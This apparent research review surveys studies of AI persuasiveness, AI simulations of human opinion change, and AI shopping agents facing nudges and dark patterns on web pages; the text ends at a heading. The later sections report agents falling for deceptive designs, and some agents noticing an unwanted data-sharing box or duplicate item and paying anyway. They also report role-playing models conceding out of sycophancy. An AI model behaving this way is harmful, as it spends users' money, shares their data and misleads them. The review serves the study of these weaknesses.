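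A follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 gave a weaker result. The model was more persuasive than people only when arguing for wrong answers. The human figures came from the earlier study, so participants weren't randomly assigned to a human or AI persuader.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did well because it wrote with more conviction. They counted words such as "completely" and "totally", and estimated that these words accounted for about 1.4 percentage points of Claude's lead of roughly 8. Claude also wrote more, about 70 words per question compared with 14 for the human persuaders. The same calculation attributed 4.8 points to word count, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. The quiz results therefore fit an explanation based on quantity about as well as one based on conviction.

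The 2026 contests are evidence against conviction as a general explanation for the AI persuaders' lead over human ones. The AI persuaders used fewer words expressing conviction than the humans did, and adjusting for this difference did not reduce their lead. They also hedged less, but that did not explain their lead either. Emphatic wording may still help in a quick quiz, where a person has little to judge by except how sure the other party sounds.

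### The meta-analysis

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled difference, measured as Hedges' *g*, was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 counts as small.

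In these studies, AI systems persuaded people about as well as humans did. This would be true if both had a large effect, and also if neither had any.

The average also covers different kinds of experiments. About 76% of the variation between their results came from something other than sampling error. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. Seven of the comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation. If AI persuaders win by supplying a lot of information in reply to what someone says, limiting both sides to one short text removes most of that advantage. The average of roughly zero also includes a clear win for the AI in the quiz with Claude, which is one of the seven studies.

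Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the topic explained the variation between studies. None had a significant effect on its own. A formula combining all three explained 82% of the variation, and in it conversations were more persuasive than single messages. But the researchers estimated six quantities from 12 results, and they warn that the formula may fit noise. It also implied that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. *The levers of political persuasion* provides better evidence on format, because Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned people to a conversation or a static message.

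I give the 2026 contests more weight than the meta-analysis in judging how today's systems compare with people, because the contests used newer models, real conversations and much stronger human opponents. The meta-analysis is still a fair summary of how older models performed, mostly with short texts.

### Advice that does not push

The age of the model can't explain every null result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT-5.5 and real money, and detected no effect from the conversations. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with the AI, some with another participant and some with nobody. After exclusions, the study included 572 people, counting those who gave the advice.

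| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90–29.70 |
| Another person | £28.30 | £24.50–32.20 |
| Nobody | £30.40 | £26.20–34.50 |

People rated the AI as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than human advisers, by at least 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The AI also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation against 65. But none of the differences in donations was statistically significant, and the AI is unlikely to have raised donations by more than about £1.

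In the Save the Children experiment, by contrast, an AI raised donations by a fifth of the money available. People in that experiment were dividing a pound they already had, while those in the study by Maier and colleagues were dividing a prize they would probably never win. I suspect the instructions mattered more than this difference in stakes. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to get people to donate and how to do it, whereas Maier and colleagues told theirs only that somebody would ask for advice and that it should keep to the subject. When the AI in the Maier study named a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested, and in 87% of conversations it endorsed what the person was already inclined to do. When the same model was asked directly how to split the money, with no one to advise, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times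 out of 20.

A large amount of text does not persuade anyone unless it favours a particular conclusion. A reader's opinion of an adviser is also not a good substitute for measuring what the reader does, because someone who calls a chatbot "convincing" may mean that it agreed with them.

### Conversations about climate change

Politics may be an easier subject than the environment. The closest check is a 2025 trial, *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* (Czarnek and colleagues), in which 1,947 people gave their main reservation about climate change. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) and worry about the economic effects of climate policies (8%). For one group, a model then tried to address that reservation with facts. A second group talked to the model about something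 irrelevant, and a third group also read a standard statement of the scientific consensus.

The conversation substantially reduced people's conviction in their reservation, unlike the consensus statement. It also made them more willing to make sacrifices and increased donations to a climate charity. The effect was smaller among Republicans than among Democrats and independents, but still present. About 35–40% of the effect remained after a month. The conversation had only a small effect on general beliefs and attitudes about the climate, so people gave up a particular objection more readily than they changed their overall outlook. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn found a similar pattern in the experiment with the talking whale, where product choices changed but broader climate beliefs did not change consistently.

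Other trials have found smaller effects. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* (Hornsey and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 949 and 333 people, in which conversations with ChatGPT slightly reduced sceptics' confidence in their views and slightly increased their intentions to act. The effect on scepticism itself was inconsistent and did not last. Six rounds of conversation worked no better than three, so the five-round limit in the environmental messaging experiment probably doesn't explain its chatbot's limited effect.

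AI systems can have little effect on people who already agree with them, as well as on people who are too sceptical. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about the climate. Some discussed which personal actions cut emissions most with a model that had the relevant figures and tailored its advice. Afterwards they were more inclined to take high-impact actions than people who had searched the web (3.56 against 3.36 on the scale of intentions). They were perhaps also more inclined than people who had done neither (3.40), but that difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Support for climate policies was about 86 out of 100 with the conversation and 85 without any intervention, so there was little room for it to rise.

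Something similar may explain why political effects vary. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. One possible reason is that most Americans had already heard the arguments about Trump many times, whereas a well-informed persuader can tell people much that is new about an obscure policy proposal. In the 2026 contests, the AI's lead over human participants' persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

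The size of the effect also depends on whether a study measures attitudes or behaviour. Donations rose sharply in one experiment, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated and that information-dense conversations were worse at getting people to take political action. An AI system that is good at changing people's ratings may need a different approach to change what they do.

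These results make the gap in the environmental messaging experiment look less like a fixed difference between people and models. People who discussed policy with the AI persuaders of 2025 and 2026 moved by about 0.13 of the scale after subtracting the effect of a neutral chat, slightly more than the simulated participants' intentions moved. The questions and scales differed, so this comparison doesn't show that people are more persuadable than models. It is quite possible, though, that the environmental chatbot was not very good at persuading people.

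## AI systems playing people, compared with the people

The simulated participants in the environmental messaging experiment shifted much further than the people they were playing. Such exaggeration is common but not universal. Some models reject arguments that changed a real person's mind, and one model went from accepting most arguments to rejecting most of them when researchers reworded the role it was given.

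### A model arguing with a model

*The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, discussed climate change. One copy played a sceptic who opened by calling climate change a hoax. The other wrote a single argument, and the sceptic replied, then answered a fixed question about whether it was now convinced. The argument was either plain or in one of nine styles, such as giving facts, conveying trust, offering emotional support or expressing admiration. Each style was tested in 100 conversations at each of three levels of stubbornness.

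The stubbornness came from the sceptic's instructions, and a sentence of these can make a simulated person easy or hard to persuade. The soft sceptic was told it was "not entirely sure" that climate change is real, and the hard one that it was "difficult to convince". On average, persuasion succeeded 48% less often with the moderate sceptic than with the soft one, and 73% less often with the hard sceptic than with the moderate one. The hard sceptic gave in roughly a seventh as often as the soft one (0.52 × 0.27 ≈ 0.14).

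The researchers then showed crowd workers pairs of the arguments and asked them to pick the more convincing one. Both audiences preferred facts, trust, support and admiration to appeals to group identity or open disagreement, but in a different order. Trust and emotional support each persuaded the moderate sceptic more than half the time, while facts came fourth. The crowd workers put facts first by a wide margin, which fits the later finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that much of AI systems' persuasive effect on people comes from the information they provide.

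The workers saw only arguments that had already convinced the model, and they judged the arguments without reporting any change in their own views. The experiment therefore compares which arguments the model and the workers prefer, and can't show which of them is easier to persuade.

### One simulated reader for each person

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, measured changes of view in both people and the AI systems playing them. They asked 391 British adults about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Participants rated a statement on each subject from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments and rated it again. The comments came from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it.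 Some sets of comments leaned in favour, some against, and some were more neutral.

This gave 1,173 pairs of ratings. For each pair, six models received the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the subject and starting rating, along with the same three comments. The models then predicted the second rating.

| Model | Human rating minus simulated rating, on average | Average size of the error |
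|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's average gap was statistically significant after correction for testing six models. A model can have a gap near zero and still make large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Mini, for example, had the smallest gap but the second-largest error. The gap is also a poor test of persuadability. If simulated readers moved too far towards whatever they had read, the excess after favourable comments would offset the excess after hostile ones. Pohl and colleagues did find differences for particular subjects and sets of comments that cancelled out in the total.

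The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but in smaller steps. In an invented example, 25 of 100 people move by two points and the rest don't move, while 60 of their 100 simulated counterparts move by one point. The models would look more than twice as persuadable if we counted changes, but their average change would be only slightly larger, at 0.6 points compared with 0.5 for people.

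Most of the models also put too many people in the neutral position and too few at the extremes. Some of the opinion change they produced may therefore be a shift towards neutral that has little to do with the comments. The experiment had no group of simulated readers given irrelevant text, which would have shown how much.

The starting rating was essential. When the models had to guess it from the rest of the profile, all six got the spread of opinions wrong, and their final ratings differed significantly from people's in every case. In tests on three models, leaving out demographic details and personality scores had no consistent effect as long as the model still had the starting rating. The usual way to describe a simulated participant, with a list of characteristics, therefore leaves out the person's existing opinion, which is the most useful fact about them.

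Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" in longer simulations, where the answers from one round are the starting views for the next. Even a simulation that begins with real opinions can move away from them, and its predictions probably get worse as it does.

### Replies that changed someone's mind

Posters on the same forum mark a reply with the symbol delta when it has changed their view, which provides a record of real persuasion. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies to 2,262 posts. One reply in each pair had earned a delta without further discussion, and the other had not. Eight models played the poster, read one reply at a time and judged whether it had changed their view.

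The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the real posters about 59% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, about 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. However, the models had only the post to work from, and the researchers did not test how well another person would do with the same information. Pohl's participants often disagreed about which comments were convincing, so a person standing in for the poster might not do much better than the models.

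By construction, people accept half of the replies. A model's acceptance rate follows from its two kinds of error, each as a share of all its judgments. False negatives are replies that persuaded the poster but not the model, and false positives are the reverse:

> acceptance rate = 50% − false negatives + false positives

| Model | False negatives | False positives | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
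| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.7% | 21.8% | 50.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 8.0% | 37.6% | 79.6% |

The models erred in different directions. Four of the eight accepted too many replies, three accepted too few, and MiniMax accepted about the right number. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 erred in opposite directions.

However, the 50% for people is a product of the pairing. On the forum, most replies presumably fail, and that changes the comparison. GLM-4.7 accepted about 38% of the successful replies and 27% of the failed ones. If only one reply in 20 succeeded, posters would accept 5% of replies, while GLM-4.7 would accept

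> 0.05 × 38.2% + 0.95 × 26.8% ≈ 27%

By the same calculation, Gemini would accept about 76%. GLM-4.7 would accept more replies than the posters do whenever the posters accept fewer than about 30%. A model that looks stubborn on a balanced set of arguments could therefore be too easily persuaded by the forum's usual mix of replies. This calculation may overstate the difference between the models and the posters, because posters may ignore some replies and some posters were persuaded only later in a discussion. But the large difference between GLM and Gemini doesn't depend on this calculation.

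### What moves models and what moves people

Chen and colleagues also estimated which features of a post and its replies were associated with a change of mind. The table gives odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with more acceptance. An odds ratio of 1.46 would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to 59%, 1.15 would raise it to 53%, and 0.91 would lower it to 48%.

| Feature | People | Models |
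|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply with little wording in common with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Bullet points or other formatting | 1.06 (just short of significant) | 1.05 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
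| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

Long replies with links tended to persuade both people and models. The clearest difference was that people were more receptive to replies that introduced something new, while models were more receptive to replies that stayed close to the original post. Models were also harder to persuade when the post was long, perhaps because a longer post gave them more of the original position to continue. Formatting had almost the same association with persuasion in both groups, so there is little evidence here that bullet points are especially persuasive to models.

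These are correlations in replies that people happened to write. Longer replies may do well because they contain better arguments, and padding a weak reply might not help.

The difference between people and models also varied with the type of appeal. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, but the size of that gap is uncertain because only around 60 replies, about 1% of the total, were of this kind. Most combinations that included an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or expert authority, persuaded models more often than people. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility persuaded people 57% of the time and models 66%.

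This result seems to conflict with Breum and colleagues' finding that a simulated sceptic responded more to emotional support than people did. But offering warmth is different from trying to evoke fear or sympathy, and the model they used, Llama 2, is much older than most of those in the later experiment. The two results don't support a general rule about how models respond to emotion. The evidence about people is more consistent, as they favoured facts in one experiment and new material in the other.

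Models playing different people also vary less than the people do in which arguments they rank as convincing. Pohl and colleagues asked each simulated reader to rank the three comments by how convincing they were, and these rankings had almost no correlation with those of the matching people (between −0.04 and 0.02). People disagreed so much that no single ranking could have predicted theirs well, but the models tended to favour the same comments whichever person they were playing. A campaign message tested on simulated readers could therefore appear to persuade nearly everyone when real readers would be divided.

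### Playing the poster or watching the poster

In a second version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues told the models that they were outside observers and asked them to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The posts, replies and definition of success were the same. All eight models became more resistant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's false negatives rose from 8.0% to 38.2% and its false positives fell from 37.6% to 8.6%, so its acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20%.

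Both versions concern the same event, so a model that was only predicting the poster should give the same answer in each. Chen and colleagues suggest that playing the poster brings out sycophancy. The model receives the challenge as a message addressed to it and tends to concede, as chat assistants often do. That pressure is weaker when the challenge is addressed to somebody else. If they are right, part of a simulated person's persuadability comes from the assistant's own tendency to concede.

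The observer version also brought most of the models' cues closer to people's, but made the models too resistant overall. When people make such judgments, they tend to err the other way, usually thinking that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves.

### Exaggeration across many experiments

Exaggeration is common in larger collections of experiments. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) reran 156 psychology and management experiments with three models. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, but these were consistently larger than in people. The models also produced effects where people had shown none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model produced a significant result for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in the original experiments.

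In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they were systematically too large. An earlier analysis from the same project found a correlation of 0.85. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that the correlation was low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups.

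AI systems can give realistic answers when playing people without accurately reproducing how a message changes those answers. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models play 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in a trial of climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24–26 points out of 100 against 23–24. But when estimating the messages' effects, their errors were about twice as large as the regressions', at around 9 points against 4.

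One reason was that the models tied action too closely to belief. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with how much they did in a task that earned tree plantings. The correlation was 0.39 in one model's simulated answers, and 0.75 when the model was instructed to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour. A simulated person who accepts an argument is therefore too likely to act on it, which may help explain the inflated intentions in the environmental messaging experiment.

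AI systems playing people do not always exaggerate the effect of a message, and sometimes they understate it. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) recreated an experiment in which Americans read that 79% of the country thinks people should try to fight global warming. The message raised people's estimates of public support by 0.351 standard deviations. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the same respondents, its estimates rose by only 0.065 standard deviations, and four other models also moved less than people. The researchers singled out this result after seeing the data, but the difference is far larger than sampling error would produce.

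Sonnet did match the effect on people's intentions to speak up about the climate. But that effect was only 0.007 standard deviations, so a simulation that never responded to anything would have matched it too. A close match is good evidence only where the message had a real effect on people.

In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), the same AI persuader debated with people and with models given those people's profiles. A judging model scored the persuader's performance at 7.85 with people and 7.50 with the simulations. This is further evidence against models being more persuadable than people, but it is weak because the scores reflect another model's opinion of the conversations.

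### Correcting simulated effects or only ranking messages

Simulated effects are usually too large, and researchers disagree about what to do with them. Some want to correct them by dividing by the factor by which the model exaggerates, which should give a usable estimate if that factor is similar everywhere. Shao and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments, estimating the factor for each experiment from the others. The uncorrected predictions had 10% less squared error than a forecast of no effect for every message, and the corrected predictions had 66% less.

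Another method uses new human data from the experiment in question. In the version that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers run a small human sample, simulate the same people, and simulate many more people from the same population:

> corrected average = human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for the larger group)

The weight λ depends on how well the model predicts people, and it falls towards zero if the model is useless. Suppose a message moves 200 people up by 2 points on average. The model moves up by an average of 11 points when it plays those people and 12 points when it plays 10,000 others. With λ at 1, the corrected average is 2 − (11 − 12) = 3 points. The model's exaggeration cancels out because it is in both of the model's averages. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that the 200 people were slightly harder to move than the rest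 of the population.

This method protects against bias even if the model is inaccurate, provided the samples are large enough and come from the same population. But it does little to reduce the amount of human data needed. In one application, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13% in effective sample size. Researchers who can afford the human sample may reasonably skip the simulation.

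Li and Ji take the opposing view that, where nobody has checked simulated effects against real ones, researchers should use simulations only to choose which messages to test on people. They accept calibration where suitable human data exist. They argue that a correction that works in one setting may not work in another, because the errors varied irregularly with the outcome, the country and the prompt. Showing the models the answers of similar people made individual predictions more realistic but worsened the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Choosing messages to test is less demanding because the simulation only has to rank them correctly, even if it gets the size of every effect wrong.

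But simulations can also get the order of effects wrong, especially when the real effects are small and close together. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations that got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller ones. The strategies in the environmental messaging experiment had ranked highest with AI audiences but had little effect on people.

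Dividing every effect by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. It can help a researcher decide whether the best message would do enough good to be worth its cost, but only if the factor is right. A factor learned from an older model may not suit a newer one. A researcher who had learned to halve simulated effects would have cut Sonnet's 0.065 to about 0.03, when the effect on people was 0.351.

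## AI agents and people facing the same nudges and deceptive web pages

An AI agent that buys a coffee machine for its owner makes the choice itself, whereas a model playing a sceptic or a commuter predicts somebody else's response. Researchers can give people the same web page and instructions as the agent, then compare their choices without any role-play. Most of these experiments test the design of a page rather than an argument.

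*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) defines a *nudge* as any part of how options are presented that shifts choices without removing an option or changing the incentives. A shop can select one product in advance (a default), suggest one, or make one easier to notice. A *dark pattern* is a deceptive design that steers users towards what the website's owner wants, regardless of what the users came to do. For example, a florist's site might add premium delivery to every order unless the buyer unticks a box. Unlike an argument, the ticked box gives no reasons that the buyer could check and reject, and it works if the buyer does nothing. A label such as "best seller" falls between an argument and a ticked box, because a true one is weak evidence that the product is good.

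### A game with hidden prizes

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game that people had played in an earlier experiment. The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding unknown numbers of different prizes. The player knows what each prize is worth and can spend points, usually 2 per look, to see how many of one prize a basket holds. If prize A is worth 10 points and prize B is worth 20, a basket with six As and three Bs is worth 120 points, or 112 after four looks at 2 points each. Random choices earn 150 points on average, and the best possible play earns about 184.

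The researchers then added nudges to some rounds.

| Nudge | What the player met | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | An offer of the basket with the most prizes, before play | 88% chose it (51% without the offer) | 89–100% |
| Early suggestion | A tip to consider a random basket, with its largest number shown free | 37% chose it | 62–99% |
| Late suggestion | A tip to switch to a new basket after choosing | 34% switched | Five models above people, one about level, two below (13% and 15%) |
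| Highlighting | One prize cheaper to inspect (1 point instead of 3) | 81% looked there first (58% without) | Three models above people (88–98%), the rest below |

"Hypersensitive" describes the models' response to early suggestions well, since every model took them far more often than people did. It fits their responses to the other nudges less well. Two models responded to the default about as much as people did, and most responded less than people to the highlighting. The highlighting also changed the price of information, so it isn't strictly a nudge. Still, when the discount was on a prize that was a poor place to look first, people ignored it more often than any model did.

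Accepting a nudge was sometimes the right choice. The default was usually a good basket, and it raised people's earnings from 161 points to 175. GPT-4o mini played poorly on its own, so it was right to accept the default, which raised its earnings from 143 points to almost 180. The early suggestions are better evidence of a fault in the models. GPT-4o and people both earned 171 points without the suggestions. People earned 172 with them, but every model earned less than 159, so GPT-4o lost at least 12 points.

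Cherep and colleagues tried two remedies for the models' excess response to nudges. They asked the models to reason step by step, and they showed the models 12 games that people had played, including some in which the player refused a nudge. The examples made some models search more like people, but neither remedy removed the excess response. The researchers did not try further training.

### Shopping for somebody else

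In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the same group used a more realistic setting, an online shop where 17 models and 30 people chose between the same 50 pairs of products. In two-thirds of the trials, one product carried an extra line, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a recommendation from experts.

The extra line made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. Its effect on models ranged from −4 to 37 points, and only eight of the 17 models were affected more than people. The study's largest effects, up to 62 points, came from pairs of products with identical ratings and prices. The human participants never saw those pairs, and people would probably also rely more on the extra line if two products were otherwise the same.

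An agent's response to these labels also depends heavily on the preferences its user has stated. When Cherep, Ma and colleagues told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the labels almost disappeared, but the models followed the labels nearly every time when told that the user valued such recommendations highly. In the main experiment the user had expressed no preference, so the models had little besides the labels to base a choice on.

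Newer models still respond strongly to nudges. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in a rebuilt version of the online grocery store from *Who can be nudged?* (Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, 2021), which had studied 1,561 people. Agents running on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked one of two products in each of six categories. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so that agents would choose the promoted product half the time if the nudge had no effect.

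| Nudge | Promoted product chosen, reasoning off | Promoted product chosen, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Product selected in advance | 92% | 86% |
| Product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened the effect of the label, but the results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning. With reasoning, it did so 48% of the time, which means the default had no effect. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) describes a related test of three models that pick from a list without writing any text. These models responded most strongly to automatic nudges, the type that includes defaults.

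Halimeh and colleagues report that their agents responded more to the nudges than the people in the original experiment did. The comparison spans five years and two languages, so it is stronger evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. The default is a fairer test of susceptibility than customer satisfaction, because a shopper with no other preference has good reason to choose the product with the most satisfied customers but much less reason to choose one already in the basket.

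### Two tests of dark patterns

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet, each containing one dark pattern that a careful user could avoid. Of these tasks, 600 were on AI-generated websites and 100 were on saved copies of real sites. Two hundred people did tasks from both sets without being warned about the dark patterns.

The dark patterns worked on people 31% of the time on the generated sites and 33% on the real ones. They worked on the six main agents 60–79% of the time on the generated sites and 55–71% on the real ones. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated tasks, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and never ended up with the unwanted result, so the dark patterns caused the failures.

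Agents did worst against obstruction and social proof. Obstruction, which makes the user's preferred action harder, worked on agents 86–100% of the time, compared with 44% for people. Social proof, which uses claims about what other customers do, worked on agents 60–94% of the time, compared with 18% for people. Sneaking, such as slipping an extra item into the basket, often worked on both agents (50–86%) and people (55%). Warnings helped only partly. When the researchers told four of the models exactly which kind of trick a page contained, the trick still worked 39–50% of the time, more often than on people who had no warning.

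Dark patterns worked more often on larger models and with longer reasoning. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, they worked about 40% of the time on the smallest model and 74% on the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason longer raised their success rate from about 38% to 71%, although the rate barely changed for OpenAI's o3. In one task, Gemini was asked to buy the best air fryer and saw a pop-up urging it to buy Air Fryer B before stocks ran out. With little reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With more reasoning, it also closed the pop-up, but later took it as a clue that Air Fryer B was worthwhile and bought it.

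Some of this trend may reflect larger models' greater competence. The smallest Qwen model completed only 12% of its tasks, and at least 44% of its runs ended with neither the correct result nor the one the dark pattern's designer intended. An agent that fails before reaching the checkout can't be deceived there. In the runs that reached either result, the dark pattern worked at least three-quarters of the time on the smallest model and at least 74% of the time on the largest. Susceptibility may therefore not have grown with size.

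Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, found no detectable difference between agents and people in susceptibility to dark patterns. The researchers used a browser extension to insert the patterns into live shopping sites, and 25 of the 29 human participants believed they were part of the sites.

| | DECEPTICON | SusBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 600 on generated sites, 100 on saved real sites | 313 on 55 live sites |
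| People | 200 | 29, mostly young, all frequent online shoppers |
| Dark pattern worked on people | 31% and 33% | 32.5% |
| Dark pattern worked on agents | 60–79% and 55–71% | 32–38% |

### Why the results disagree

People gave in about a third of the time in both studies, so the studies differ in their results for agents. The underlying models don't explain the difference, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 appear in both. The small human sample in SusBench doesn't explain it either, because around 300 human trials are enough to detect a gap of 40 percentage points, though they could miss a gap of a few points.

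The software around the model explains part of the difference. SusBench tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's computer-use agents and Browser Use, a popular open-source program. Most of the main results in DECEPTICON come from a simpler program. DECEPTICON also tested the two companies' own agents in a smaller run of 60 tasks, and the dark patterns worked on them only 47% and 42% of the time. With so few tasks, those figures could be off by about 12 points either way, so they are compatible with the 36–38% that SusBench found for the same companies' agents. They may also understate how susceptible the agents are, because the agents failed 28% and 38% of the tasks outright.

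The tasks probably explain much of the rest. In SusBench, agents resisted fake social proof about 93% of the time, almost the reverse of the result in DECEPTICON. One SusBench example uses social pressure to promote a free trial, which the agent can decline by clicking "No, thanks". SusBench instructions are specific, giving details such as the colour and size of a jacket, so an agent can refuse the trial because it has nothing to do with the jacket. An instruction to buy the "best" air fryer leaves the agent to decide what counts as best, so a claim about popularity looks relevant. If this is right, agents are good at ignoring distractions but often fail to discount a biased hint about the task itself.

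The overall rate at which people or agents fall for "dark patterns" also depends on which patterns a study includes. SusBench has no separate category for obstruction, where agents did worst in DECEPTICON, but it does include buttons that merely make the wrong choice more prominent, which almost no person or agent fell for. Both studies also used models that were several releases old by late 2026.

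All five agents in SusBench left preselected options in place more often than people did. The agents avoided these options 13–37% of the time, compared with 44% for people. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, but they are in the same direction as the grocery experiment's results on defaults.

### Different reasons for the same mistake

Agents and people can fail at equal rates for different reasons. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents and 22 people on 16 dark patterns, and both groups had trouble with hidden information, bad defaults and trick questions. People failed because they skimmed the page or followed habit. For example, some created an unnecessary account because websites often require one.

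Agents more often failed because they put finishing the task first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a ticked box that shared the user's data, but left it ticked because the task didn't require changing it. Another page secretly added a second item to the basket. Seven in ten people corrected the order, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate and paid for it anyway. The commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes asked the user before accepting terms or sharing data, as their developers had built them to do.

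Whether an agent is more easily fooled than a person can also depend on how its software shows it the page. In SusBench, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided disguised advertisements 84% of the time when it worked from screenshots alone, but 47% of the time with Browser Use, a program that draws boxes around buttons. The boxes sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" above a fake button. The model avoided pop-up advertisements more often with Browser Use (93%) than from screenshots alone (66%), as the program could mark a close button that was hard to see.

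None of these experiments was designed to compare human persuaders with AI ones. The labels in the shops referred to customers and experts, and no experiment tested labels that referred to other AI agents. DECEPTICON comes closest, because Gemini models generated the pages for 600 tasks and the other 100 came from real websites built for human visitors. All six agents fell for tricks more often on the generated pages than on the real ones, by about 5 percentage points on average, while people did so 2 points less often. But obstruction and social proof, the two kinds of trick that worked best on the agents, made up 32% of the generated tasks and 11% of the real ones. That difference could produce the same pattern regardless of who wrote the pages.

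## Whether a message counts for more when labelled human or AI

In the simplest experiments, a model receives the same message twice, with only the source label changed. Models in these experiments yield much more often to human *experts* than to other models. The evidence that they favour people in general is weaker. They give the views of a user's friends about as much weight as those of other models, and several recent models respond almost equally to the user's opinion and another AI's.

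### Experts, friends and other models

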